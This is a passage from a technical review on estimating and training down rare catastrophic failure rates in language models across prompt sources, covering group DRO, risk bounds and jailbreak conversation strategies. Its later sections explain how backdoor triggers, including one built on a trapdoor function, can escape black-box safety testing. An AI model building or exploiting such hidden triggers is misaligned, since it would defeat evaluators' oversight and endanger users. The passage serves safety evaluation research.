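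Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from new queries. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. They then used the evaluation set to forecast how likely the worst deployment query was to exceed various levels of harm, and the forecasts were good. But the split seems to have put rewordings of the same requests on both sides, which would make the deployment queries easier to forecast than entirely new requests. The forecast also applies only to further queries from the same distribution.

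### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

A more recent method, logit path extrapolation, also uses an unsafe version of the model but doesn't weight the answers. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The method mixes the logits of the two models and varies the share $\alpha$ that comes from the original. Its developers found that, once the mixed model complies with a harmful request less than half the time, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. If the mixed model complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$, extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives an estimated compliance rate of $10^{-4}$ for the original model.

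They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using harmful requests that the model had refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts (sampled answers), and it did better than importance sampling.

That figure measures how well the method ranks requests by risk. A method could get every probability wrong by a factor of 100 and still put the requests in the right order, so the result doesn't show that 30 times fewer rollouts would give an equally accurate estimate of the failure rate.

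One critic objected that the unsafe version may fail in different ways from the original. In the critic's example, the unsafe version often calls the user a numbskull and almost never a buffoon, while the original says "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Extrapolation would then account only for "numbskull" and give an insult rate of one in a million, about 11 times too low.

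The critic suggested limiting how much more likely each token can be in the mixed model than in the original. Multiplying these limits over an answer gives a number $A$, and no event can be more than $A$ times as likely in the mixed model as in the original. So if the mixed model fails at a rate $q$, the original fails at a rate of at least $q/A$. The tester can use this lower bound to prove that the original is dangerous, but proving that it's safe would require an upper bound.

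Like importance sampling, the experiment dealt with one prompt at a time. The developers say that the method could also estimate the failure rate for a source by extrapolating the failure rate of a whole red-teaming process. But prompts within a source differ, and a few that don't follow the general trend can make a straight-line extrapolation wrong. Suppose the compliance rate for most prompts falls tenfold with each 0.1 rise in $\alpha$, from 10% at $\alpha = 0.5$ to $10^{-6}$ at $\alpha = 1$, but the rate for one prompt in a thousand stays at 10%. A line fitted to the early points would give about $10^{-6}$ for the source, while the true rate would be about $10^{-4}$. A worst-source figure built from such estimates could be far too low, and no confidence bound would reveal the error.

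### Bounds for conversations and system prompts

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, come closer to bounding a list of sources. Their framework, C3LLM, defines probability distributions over conversations in which a user asks five questions. For each of 68 harmful goals, 28 chemical or biological and 40 in cybercrime, they collected 100 related but less harmful questions. They then defined four ways to string the questions together:

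- pick questions at random, sometimes with a jailbreak added in front;
- move between questions with similar meanings;
- do the same, but end on a question close to the harmful goal;
- move towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

The last of these adapts to the model during a conversation, but each conversation is still an independent draw from a fixed procedure, so the statistics apply. An attacker's strategy can therefore be a source, provided the attacker doesn't learn from one conversation to the next.

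For each goal and strategy, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer. The most effective strategy differed between models. On cybercrime, the strategy of random questions and jailbreaks was the most effective against DeepSeek-R1, with a median interval of 72% to 94%. The same strategy was the least effective against Claude Sonnet 4, with a median interval of 3% to 21%, compared with about 20% to 47% for the strategy that ended near the goal.

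The guarantee applies to these constructed distributions, and it is much better at showing danger than safety. Even if none of 50 conversations produces a catastrophic output, the upper limit is still 7.1%. (The rule of three gives 6%, but the limit is higher here because a two-sided interval allows only half of the error probability on each side.) Wang and colleagues report this limit for Nova Premier on cybercrime under two of the strategies.

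Their published summary isn't a worst-source bound either, because it gives the median interval over all the goals in a category, and about half of the goals have higher upper limits than that. The individual intervals could support a worst-source bound, since the highest upper limit covers the maximum without any correction. But for the intervals of all 272 combinations of goal and strategy to be valid at once, each would need a stricter confidence level, which would raise the upper limit after 50 clean conversations to about 17%.

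Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, do provide bounds that hold jointly. Their method returns a set of candidate system prompts and guarantees, with a stated probability, that every prompt in the set has a risk below a chosen limit. In one experiment, they tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries. They required the toxicity score to be at most 0.05 for 92.5% of queries, with 95% confidence. The system prompt that produced the most helpful answers failed this requirement, so the method chose a different one.

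If each system prompt is a persona, this guarantee comes close to a bound on the worst of several sources. But it covers only the system prompts that pass, so it suits a developer who can discard the rest. It doesn't help with personas that users write themselves.

For rare failures, the number of samples needed depends heavily on the choice of statistical bound. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the bounds that Zollo and colleagues use for average losses, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed average. Shrinking this margin to $10^{-6}$ takes about 1.5 trillion prompts, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of $10^{-6}$ after 3 million prompts with no failures. Zollo and colleagues also use a tighter bound, which did better in their tests.

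All of Zollo and colleagues' guarantees require test queries from the same distribution as deployment, or at least unscored examples of the deployment queries. In the second case, the method selects test queries that resemble the deployment ones and adds a margin for errors in the matching. They tried this with 40,000 scored queries from ordinary conversations and 38,961 unscored ones from a red team. Without the adjustment, the upper bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, which was invalid because the red team's actual median was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The adjusted bound was valid but about 19 times too high, at 0.0154. That margin is tolerable for median toxicity, but the method gives little help with a catastrophe rate of one in a million, because almost none of the scored queries would produce a failure.

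## Training a model against its worst source

After measuring the worst source's failure rate, a developer can try to lower it by training the model with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst listed group. Results so far are mixed, even in tests that cover only the groups listed in training.

### How the algorithm moves its weights

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, which has nothing to do with the group's share of traffic. The weight controls how strongly the model learns from that group. All groups start out equal, and each round has three steps:

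1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw an example $x$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta;x)}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss on the example, and scale the adjustment by the group's new weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x).$$

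Suppose there are three sources and $\eta_q$ is 0.5. The first round draws a role-play prompt from the persona source with a loss of 2, so that source's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ before rescaling. The second round draws an ordinary chat prompt with a loss of 0.2, so the chat source's weight grows by a factor of only $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$.

| | Role-play personas | Coding agents | Ordinary chat | Scale of the parameter step |
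|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| After round 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| After round 2 | 0.564 | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.229 |

If the two gradients are the same size, the persona prompt changes the model about 2.5 times as much as the chat prompt. If the persona loss stayed 1.8 above the chat loss, the ratio of the persona weight to the chat weight would grow by a factor of about 2.5 each time both sources were used. In practice the extra training should lower the persona loss, and the ratio stops growing once the two losses are equal.

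Oren and colleagues used an earlier version that picked the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found that version unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

They also prove that the gap between the model's worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Their bound on this gap grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so going from 3 groups to 400 would take at least about 18,000 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The proof also requires a convex loss, where any point that small adjustments can't improve is the best one, and neural networks' losses aren't convex. For non-convex problems, *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) needs further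 assumptions and guarantees only a point where small adjustments no longer help, which may not be the best model.

### Models that already fit every group

A large network can reach a loss close to zero on every training example. Its loss is then also close to zero on every group, so it has nothing left to learn from the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues argue that poor results on the worst group then come from poor generalization, meaning that the model does well on the group's training examples but not on new ones.

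They tested this on the hair-colour task described earlier and on two others, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In Waterbirds, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually go with contradictions in that dataset, so the hard cases are those where such a word appears without a contradiction.

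The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group. The strong penalty discourages large parameter values, and early stopping ends training before the model fits all the training examples.

| Training | Waterbirds | Hair colour | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | |
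| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO under standard settings as no improvement, which is right for hair colour and nearly right for MultiNLI, although Waterbirds gained 17 points. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the gains are much larger. Neither training method can then fit everything, so each has to sacrifice something, and ordinary training sacrifices the small groups. Early stopping with group DRO cost one to three points of average accuracy. (The strong penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, so its cells are empty.)

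Sagawa and colleagues got a smaller improvement by accounting for the way models generalize worse on small groups. They add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tune. The added term is ten times larger for a group with 100 examples than for one with 10,000. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

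An alternative to adaptive weights is to sample equally from every group. For convex losses, the group DRO solution is always among the best models for some fixed set of weights. For other losses, such weights may not exist, and equal sampling can do worse than ordinary training. Equal sampling came within six points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on both image tasks, but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO in the same comparison.

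A chat model may be in a similar position after safety training. If it confidently refuses every harmful request in the training set, its training loss is near zero on all sources, and reweighting the sources will change little. Regularization might help, but the evidence for it comes from tasks where errors are far more common. Even the best hair-colour classifier in the table misclassifies more than one in ten examples from the worst group.

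### Rare failures leave the weights where they are

Catastrophic outputs are also hard to train against. Suppose the loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and persona prompts lead to a catastrophe once in 10,000 times. With three sources, the algorithm would go through about 30,000 rounds between persona failures. In nearly all the other rounds the loss would be zero, so the drawn source's weight would be multiplied by $e^0 = 1$. When a failure did occur, the persona source's weight would grow by a factor of only 1.65 before rescaling. The model still wouldn't learn from the failure, because a yes-or-no detector provides no gradient.

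Reinforcement learning gets around the missing gradient by sampling answers and making the better ones more likely, but it needs both good and bad answers to compare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, study a popular version that draws several answers to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others. (The "group" in the name GRPO is this set of answers, not a prompt source.) If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ answers include both a safe and an unsafe one is

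$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}.$$

If a prompt fails once in 10,000 times, a set of eight answers has about a 0.08% chance of including a failure, or one set in 1,250. The model learns nothing about safety from the other sets.

Chen and colleagues worry mostly about the opposite extreme, prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully. When the model nearly always answers a prompt safely, they regard the lack of training signal as a sign that training has worked. That makes sense for ordinary harmful answers, but a failure rate of one in 10,000 is far too high for catastrophic ones.

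Their remedy is to train the model to make a safe reference answer more likely, which works even when all the sampled answers are equally bad. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the small model Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 38.2% of requests before this training and 3.2% after, compared with 32.6% after plain GRPO. Some of the gain may come from other changes they made at the same time, such as training only on the sampled answers that differed most in score.

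Group DRO can use the same kind of substitute, a loss that varies smoothly even when no failure occurs. This loss could be the log-probability of a particular harmful continuation, a harm score from a judge model, or how unlikely the model is to give a safe reference answer. The source weights then change in every round, though they may shift towards the wrong source.

### When the substitute and the harm diverge

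Suppose testers use the average log-probability of a harmful continuation as the loss. In source A, every prompt has a $10^{-8}$ chance of producing the continuation. In source B, almost every prompt has a $10^{-12}$ chance, but one in 10,000 contains a trigger that produces it every time. The average base-10 logarithm is $-8$ for A and about $-12$ for B, so group DRO concentrates on A. But B's true failure rate is $10^{-4}$, which is 10,000 times A's. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm would rank the sources correctly, but only if the sample included a prompt with the trigger.

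A harm score can mislead in a similar way. A source full of mildly rude answers might have an average score of 0.1, while a source that is perfect except for one catastrophe in 10,000 answers has an average of 0.0001. Group DRO would then give more weight to the rude source during training.

A safe reference answer $y^*$ has one advantage, which is that its loss puts a limit on the real failure rate. As before, $e(x)$ is the probability of a harmful answer to prompt $x$. Because $y^*$ is only one of the possible safe answers, its probability can't exceed $1 - e(x)$, and therefore

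$$-\ln \Pr(y^* \mid x) \;\ge\; -\ln\big(1 - e(x)\big) \;\ge\; e(x).$$

The average loss over a source is never smaller than the source's failure rate. This holds when the loss uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but not when it uses the average per token, as Chen and colleagues do. Even when it holds, this upper limit on the failure rate is nearly always too loose to be useful. A model that always refused, with a thousand equally likely ways to do so, would have a loss of 6.9, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

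### Robust preference training

Preference training offers a ready-made smooth loss. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers show the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and train it to favour the one people preferred. If the preferred answer $y_s$ is safe and the rejected answer $y_h$ is harmful, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

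where $\pi$ gives the current model's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of the model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as training makes the safe answer more likely relative to the harmful one, but it never quite reaches zero.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train against the group with the highest DPO loss. They use almost the same weight updates as Sagawa and colleagues, but draw groups in proportion to their size and scale up the losses of small groups to compensate. On survey data about different populations' opinions, they report better results for the worst groups and smaller gaps between groups. They acknowledge that the worst-group objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They suggest the groups could also be topics or tasks, such as helpful and harmful requests.

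If the groups were prompt sources, the DPO loss would rank their danger poorly, because it measures how much the model has changed since training began. Before training, every source has the same loss, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose the harmful answer starts with a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one source and $10^{-2}$ in another, and training makes it a thousand times less likely in the second but doesn't change it in the first. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second source's loss falls to about 0.41, so group DRO puts more weight on the first, even though the harmful answer is still ten million times more likely in the second.

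Later work covers other kinds of shift but doesn't test rare harms. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents two algorithms that still performed well when users' preferences differed from those in the training data. It leaves reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the measure it trains on, to future work. *TPO* aims for reliable behaviour across user populations and deployment environments.

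### Do the listed groups end up better off?

The most discouraging evidence comes from medicine. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on hospital records to predict outcomes such as death or readmission. The study covered five prediction tasks and three databases, one with 212,140 patients, and grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, neither group DRO nor simpler alternatives, such as sampling equally from each group, did better than ordinary training for any group. The simpler alternatives typically did better than group DRO.

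Their results also include a real case of a misleading loss. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those aged 18 to 30. The loss on each group mostly followed its death rate, so training on the group with the highest loss favours the oldest patients. But in both groups the model was equally bad at identifying which patients would die. It gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 73% of the time, compared with 89% for patients aged 30 to 45.

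Pfohl and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the part of the loss due to the death rate, and separately by basing the weights on how well the model ranked patients. Neither change made group DRO better than ordinary training. For age groups, the version based on ranking reduced performance the most. They conclude that better predictions for a particular group may require more data on it, or more informative data.

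These results probably differ from those of Sagawa and colleagues because the worst group does badly for a different reason. Their classifiers learned a shortcut, such as judging a bird by its background, when a rule that worked for every group was available. A hospital model may do badly on a group because the records don't contain enough information to predict who will die, and changing the weights can't add that information. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests only when they look like its training examples would be more like the bird classifier, so there is some reason to hope that group DRO would help.

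Pfohl and colleagues note that their large datasets could hide benefits that appear only when some groups have very little data. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested that situation on filters that check prompts for image generators. These filters often flag harmless prompts written in a dialect. The researchers divided prompts into 12 groups, by whether they were toxic or harmless and whether they were in standard American English or one of five dialects. They then trained filters on data that was 99.5% standard English.

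| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% |
| Ordinary loss, equal sampling from each group | 90.8% |
| Group DRO, with equal sampling | 91.5% |

Equal sampling accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Group DRO's extra 0.7 points mean little, because worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of about 17 points across ten training runs. When standard English made up at most 99% of the data, all three methods scored above 99% on the worst group. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend equal sampling.

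Group DRO did better in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study of safety training meant to protect a language model's refusals from later fine-tuning, the extra training that customers do on their own data. The researchers first ran a trial fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, then split the safety examples into those the model forgot and those it remembered. They repeated the safety training using group DRO on these two groups, and also exposed the model to small changes in its parameters to make the safety training harder to undo.

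A Llama model with seven billion parameters was fine-tuned on a sentiment task mixed with harmful examples, then tested on 1,000 new malicious requests. It gave harmful answers to 32.9% of them if it had received ordinary safety training, and to 20.0% if it had received the new kind. Without the two groups, the rate was 26.4%, so the grouping accounts for about half of the improvement. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size gave 28.6%, worse than not grouping at all, so the adaptive weights mattered here.

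This is encouraging, but the score combines all the malicious requests, so it doesn't show whether the weaker group improved more than the other. The groups were also types of training example, not sources of the prompts a deployed model receives.

### Gains in some harm categories and losses in others

Safety training that lowers the average risk can leave some kinds of harmful output easier to obtain. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training through reinforcement learning. For each of six harm categories, they measured how much compute an attacker needed for half of the harmful requests to succeed.

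Safety training raised the overall computation needed for one type of attack by about 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations per request. But in the safety-trained model, attacks that sought harassing content needed about five times as much computation as those that sought help with cybercrime. The training also made cybercrime and other illegal activities easier to exploit, as measured by an attacker's average success per unit of computation. The paper's text says chemical and biological weapons also got worse by this measure, but a figure caption names misinformation instead.

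Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training data is a likely cause, because typical safety datasets have more than three times as many examples of some types of harm as of others. If so, giving each type equal weight might be enough. Group DRO could go further by shifting weight to whichever type the model handles worst.

However, group DRO would have to measure the lag on the right prompts. A model may refuse every plainly worded cybercrime request in its training set and still comply when an attacker disguises the request. The training loss for cybercrime would then be close to zero, and group DRO would give the category hardly any weight. To avoid this, a developer could make each combination of harm category and attack type a separate group, if every group had enough attack prompts to train on.

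## What a bound on listed sources says about a trigger outside them

Testing or training on a list of sources can only reveal failures on prompts that at least one of the sources produces. Take any harmless model and change its answer to a single prompt, $x^*$, so that it always responds to $x^*$ with a catastrophe. If no listed source can produce $x^*$, then $D_k(x^*) = 0$ for every source $k$, and each source's failure rate is

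$$p_k = \sum_x D_k(x)\, C(M(x)) = D_k(x^*) = 0.$$

The worst listed source has a failure rate of zero, so every mixture of the listed sources does too. But if users sent only the trigger $x^*$, the model would fail every time. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make a similar point about hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. For any model, one can look for the prompt on which it hallucinates most often, and a deployment could consist entirely of that prompt.

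The altered model and the original give identical answers to every listed prompt, so testers who see only those answers can't tell the two apart. Drawing more samples doesn't help. Group DRO doesn't help either, because the loss on every listed group is already zero. Without an assumption about deployment, the only valid upper limit on the failure rate in use is 1.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how large the testers' error must be. The testers face either a safe model or one with a trigger. The trigger appears in a test prompt with probability $\tau$ and in a deployment prompt with probability $\nu$, and it always causes a catastrophe. With probability $(1-\tau)^m$, a test of $m$ independent prompts contains no trigger, and the two models then look the same. Srivastava proves that for at least one of them, the expected error of any estimate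 of the failure rate in use is at least

$$\frac{\nu}{4}\,(1-\tau)^m.$$

If $\tau$ is zero, the second factor is 1 however many prompts the testers draw. A simpler argument then doubles the constant. The true failure rates are 0 and $\nu$, so any number the testers report is at least $\nu/2$ away from one of them. For a trigger that appears in 1% of deployment prompts, that is an error of at least 0.5%, or 5,000 times a target of $10^{-6}$.

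This can happen without deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow, bought by someone who drives only in a snowy region.

Choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers may not help a red team much. Srivastava considers triggers selected by a random hash function, so that each new prompt has the same small chance of being a trigger, however the team picks it. But triggers are then just as rare in deployment, on average. A trigger can be common in use and nearly absent from tests only if somebody knows how to produce it.

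Srivastava's example of such knowledge is a trapdoor function $f$, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. The model fails whenever a prompt contains two strings $x$ and $\pi$ with $f(\pi) = x$. Someone with the key can find a matching $\pi$ for any $x$ and so turn every deployment prompt into a trigger. Testers without the key can't feasibly do this. Unlike the RSA-2048 trigger, this one doesn't require a mathematical breakthrough. But the argument depends on the testers being unable to compute $f$. If they could extract $f$ from the model's weights, they could pick any $\pi$, compute $x$, and submit the pair.

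### A trigger that a source contains but testers never draw

Now suppose that the persona source does produce $x^*$, with probability $10^{-12}$ per prompt, and that the model never fails on anything else. The source's failure rate is then $10^{-12}$, and no mixture of the listed sources can have a higher one. The worst-source bound is correct, but the testers can't confirm it. They would need a trillion prompts on average to see the trigger once, and about three trillion for a 95% chance. After 3 million clean prompts, they can report only that the failure rate is below $10^{-6}$, which is true but a million times higher than the actual rate.

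In principle, enough further testing would reveal a trigger that the listed sources produce only rarely, but no amount would reveal one that they never produce. A test that finds no catastrophic outputs is consistent with either kind of trigger, so testers can't tell from the result whether they need more samples or a different list of sources.

### When a small share of prompts comes from outside the list

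A guarantee is possible if one limits how much of the traffic comes from elsewhere. Suppose that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of deployment prompts follows some mixture of the listed sources and the remaining share $\varepsilon$ follows an unknown distribution $R$:

$$D_{\text{use}} = (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k w_k D_k + \varepsilon R.$$

If $r$ is the failure rate on $R$, the failure rate in use is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_k w_k p_k + \varepsilon r \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\max_k p_k + \varepsilon.$$

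The inequality holds because the weighted average can't exceed the largest $p_k$, and $r$ can't exceed 1. The model that fails on $x^*$ reaches the bound when all the outside prompts are $x^*$, so a tighter bound would require more assumptions.

Statisticians use the term "contamination" for the share of messages that come from outside the listed sources. Suppose testers have shown that every listed source has a failure rate of at most $10^{-6}$, and the service receives 2.5 billion messages a day.

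| Share from outside the list | Outside messages per day | Bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2,500 | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | 250,000 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1% | 25 million | $1.0 \times 10^{-2}$ |

To keep the bound near $10^{-6}$, the developer has to show that almost no traffic comes from outside the list. If the outside share is $10^{-4}$, running a thousand times as many test prompts could lower the first term from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$, but the bound would fall by only about 1%. The money for those extra prompts is better spent on finding the missing sources.

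A ceiling on $r$ would relax the requirement. If the model fails on at most 1% of outside prompts, an outside share of $10^{-4}$ adds only $10^{-6}$ to the bound. Evidence for such a ceiling has to come from how the model behaves in contexts its testers left out. The ceiling also has to hold for the outside prompts that people send, and an attacker who knows $x^*$ can push $r$ to 1.

The contamination bound assumes that the rest of the traffic matches the listed sources exactly. If the wording within those sources has changed too, a bound can use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. Because the failing prompts are one such set, the failure rate in deployment is at most $\max_k p_k + d$ if the deployment distribution is within a distance $d$ of some mixture of the listed sources. For this bound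 to be useful, $d$ also has to be around $10^{-6}$, and a new prompt template alone could make it close to 1.

### When no prompt becomes much more common

The safety factor described earlier limits how much more likely each prompt can become within its source. The same reasoning works for any tested distribution $Q$, including a mixture. If no prompt is more than $B$ times as likely in use as under $Q$, then

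$$\sum_x D_{\text{use}}(x)\,C(M(x)) \;\le\; \sum_x B\,Q(x)\,C(M(x)) \;=\; B\,p_Q,$$

where $p_Q$ is the failure rate under $Q$. With a tested rate of $10^{-9}$ and a $B$ of 1,000, the failure rate in use is at most $10^{-6}$.

For a trigger with zero probability under $Q$, no finite $B$ exists. For the trigger with probability $10^{-12}$, the bound is true but unhelpful. If $x^*$ appeared in the news and then in one prompt in a thousand, $B$ would be $10^9$, and multiplying it by the true tested rate would give the correct answer, $10^{-3}$. But the testers know only that the tested rate is below $10^{-6}$. Multiplying that by $10^9$ gives an upper bound of 1,000, which is useless because a probability is never above 1.

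One way to justify a value of $B$ is to argue that a new customer's prompts resemble a slice containing at least a fraction $s$ of the tested prompts. The slice's failure rate is then at most $1/s$ times the overall rate, as with rare combinations of features, so $B$ can be set to $1/s$.

That limit assumes all the failures fall in the slice. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, tighten it by letting the adversary choose which prompts go into the slice but not how the model's random answers turn out. In terms of the elicitation probability $e(x)$, the chance that prompt $x$ produces a failure, the worst slice has a failure rate of

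$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\max(e(x)-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

Suppose two models both fail on one in 10,000 answers overall. The first has the same risk on every prompt, so setting $\eta$ to $10^{-4}$ makes the second term zero, and the worst slice has a failure rate of only $10^{-4}$. The second fails every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never otherwise, so its worst 1% slice has a failure rate of $10^{-4}/0.01$, or 1%. The formula therefore distinguishes a risk spread evenly across prompts from one that depends on a trigger.

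To use it, testers have to sample many answers to each prompt or assume that similar prompts carry similar risks. Duchi and colleagues make that assumption when they have only one answer per input. A trigger breaks the assumption because changing one word can turn a harmless prompt into one that causes a failure.

### An average ratio instead of the largest one

A maximum ratio depends on a single prompt, and one rare prompt can make it enormous. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, use a kind of average instead. In the simplest case, the average is

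$$d_2 = \sum_x \frac{D_{\text{use}}(x)^2}{Q(x)},$$

which is the expected value of the ratio $D_{\text{use}}(x)/Q(x)$ when $x$ is a prompt from deployment. It equals 1 if the two distributions are the same. Splitting each term of the failure rate into two factors and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_x \frac{D_{\text{use}}(x)}{\sqrt{Q(x)}}\cdot\sqrt{Q(x)}\,C(M(x)) \;\le\; \sqrt{d_2\,p_Q}.$$

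The logarithm of $d_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. For any order $\alpha$ above 1, Mansour and colleagues prove the more general bound

$$\big(d_\alpha\, p_Q\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}, \qquad d_\alpha = \left[\sum_x \frac{D_{\text{use}}(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, $d_\alpha$ approaches the largest ratio $B$ and the exponent approaches 1, which brings back the bound $B\,p_Q$.

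Because of the square root, the bound is far above the tested rate when failures are rare. A tested rate of $10^{-6}$ and a $d_2$ of 2 give a bound of $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$. Mansour and colleagues also show how to construct a deployment that nearly reaches the bound, so it is close to the best possible. If every failing prompt becomes 1,000 times as likely, the failure rate rises to $10^{-3}$, yet the average ratio $d_2$ stays just below 2.

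With several sources, the divergence only has to be small between deployment and the nearest mixture of those sources. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) and *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) also measure the target's distance from the family of source mixtures. The original purpose of this work was to combine predictors trained on different sources into one that works on a new target.

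A limiting case of another theorem by Mansour and colleagues gives a bound that doesn't require searching for a mixture. If no prompt is more than $\rho$ times as likely in use as in the listed source where it is most common, the failure rate in use is at most $\rho \sum_k p_k$. In the three-source example, this bound is $1.011 \times 10^{-4}$ times $\rho$, barely more than $\rho$ times the worst source's rate.

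The best bound depends on how common the new prompts were in testing. The following table assumes that the tested failure rate is $10^{-9}$ and that one kind of prompt becomes more common while all others keep their relative shares. The last column treats that kind of prompt as if it came from outside the list.

| Share in testing | Share in use | Largest ratio | Rényi, order 2 | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
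| $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 0 | $10^{-6}$ | none | none | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The largest ratio gives the lowest bound when the tests contained a fair number of the prompts in question, and contamination does when they contained almost none. The order-2 bound is never the lowest for a shift this simple. It is more useful when many kinds of prompt change by different amounts and someone can vouch for the average ratio but not the maximum.

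In practice, nobody can calculate either ratio for a prompt that has never appeared, so $B$ and $d_2$ are assumptions about the unseen part of deployment. A developer who reports one of these bounds should state the assumed value next to it.

### Extrapolating beyond the listed mixtures

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) takes the differences between the sources as a guide to what may come next. Unlike group DRO, risk extrapolation lets each weight fall to some negative number $\lambda$, while the total must still be 1. To find the worst case with $K$ sources, give every source the minimum weight $\lambda$ and assign the remaining $1 - K\lambda$ to the source with the highest failure rate. The result is

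$$(1-K\lambda)\max_k p_k + \lambda\sum_k p_k.$$

In the three-source example with $\lambda = -1$, the persona source has a weight of 3 and the others have weights of $-1$. The extrapolated rate is

$$4 \times 10^{-4} - 1.011 \times 10^{-4} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{-4},$$

about three times the worst source's rate.

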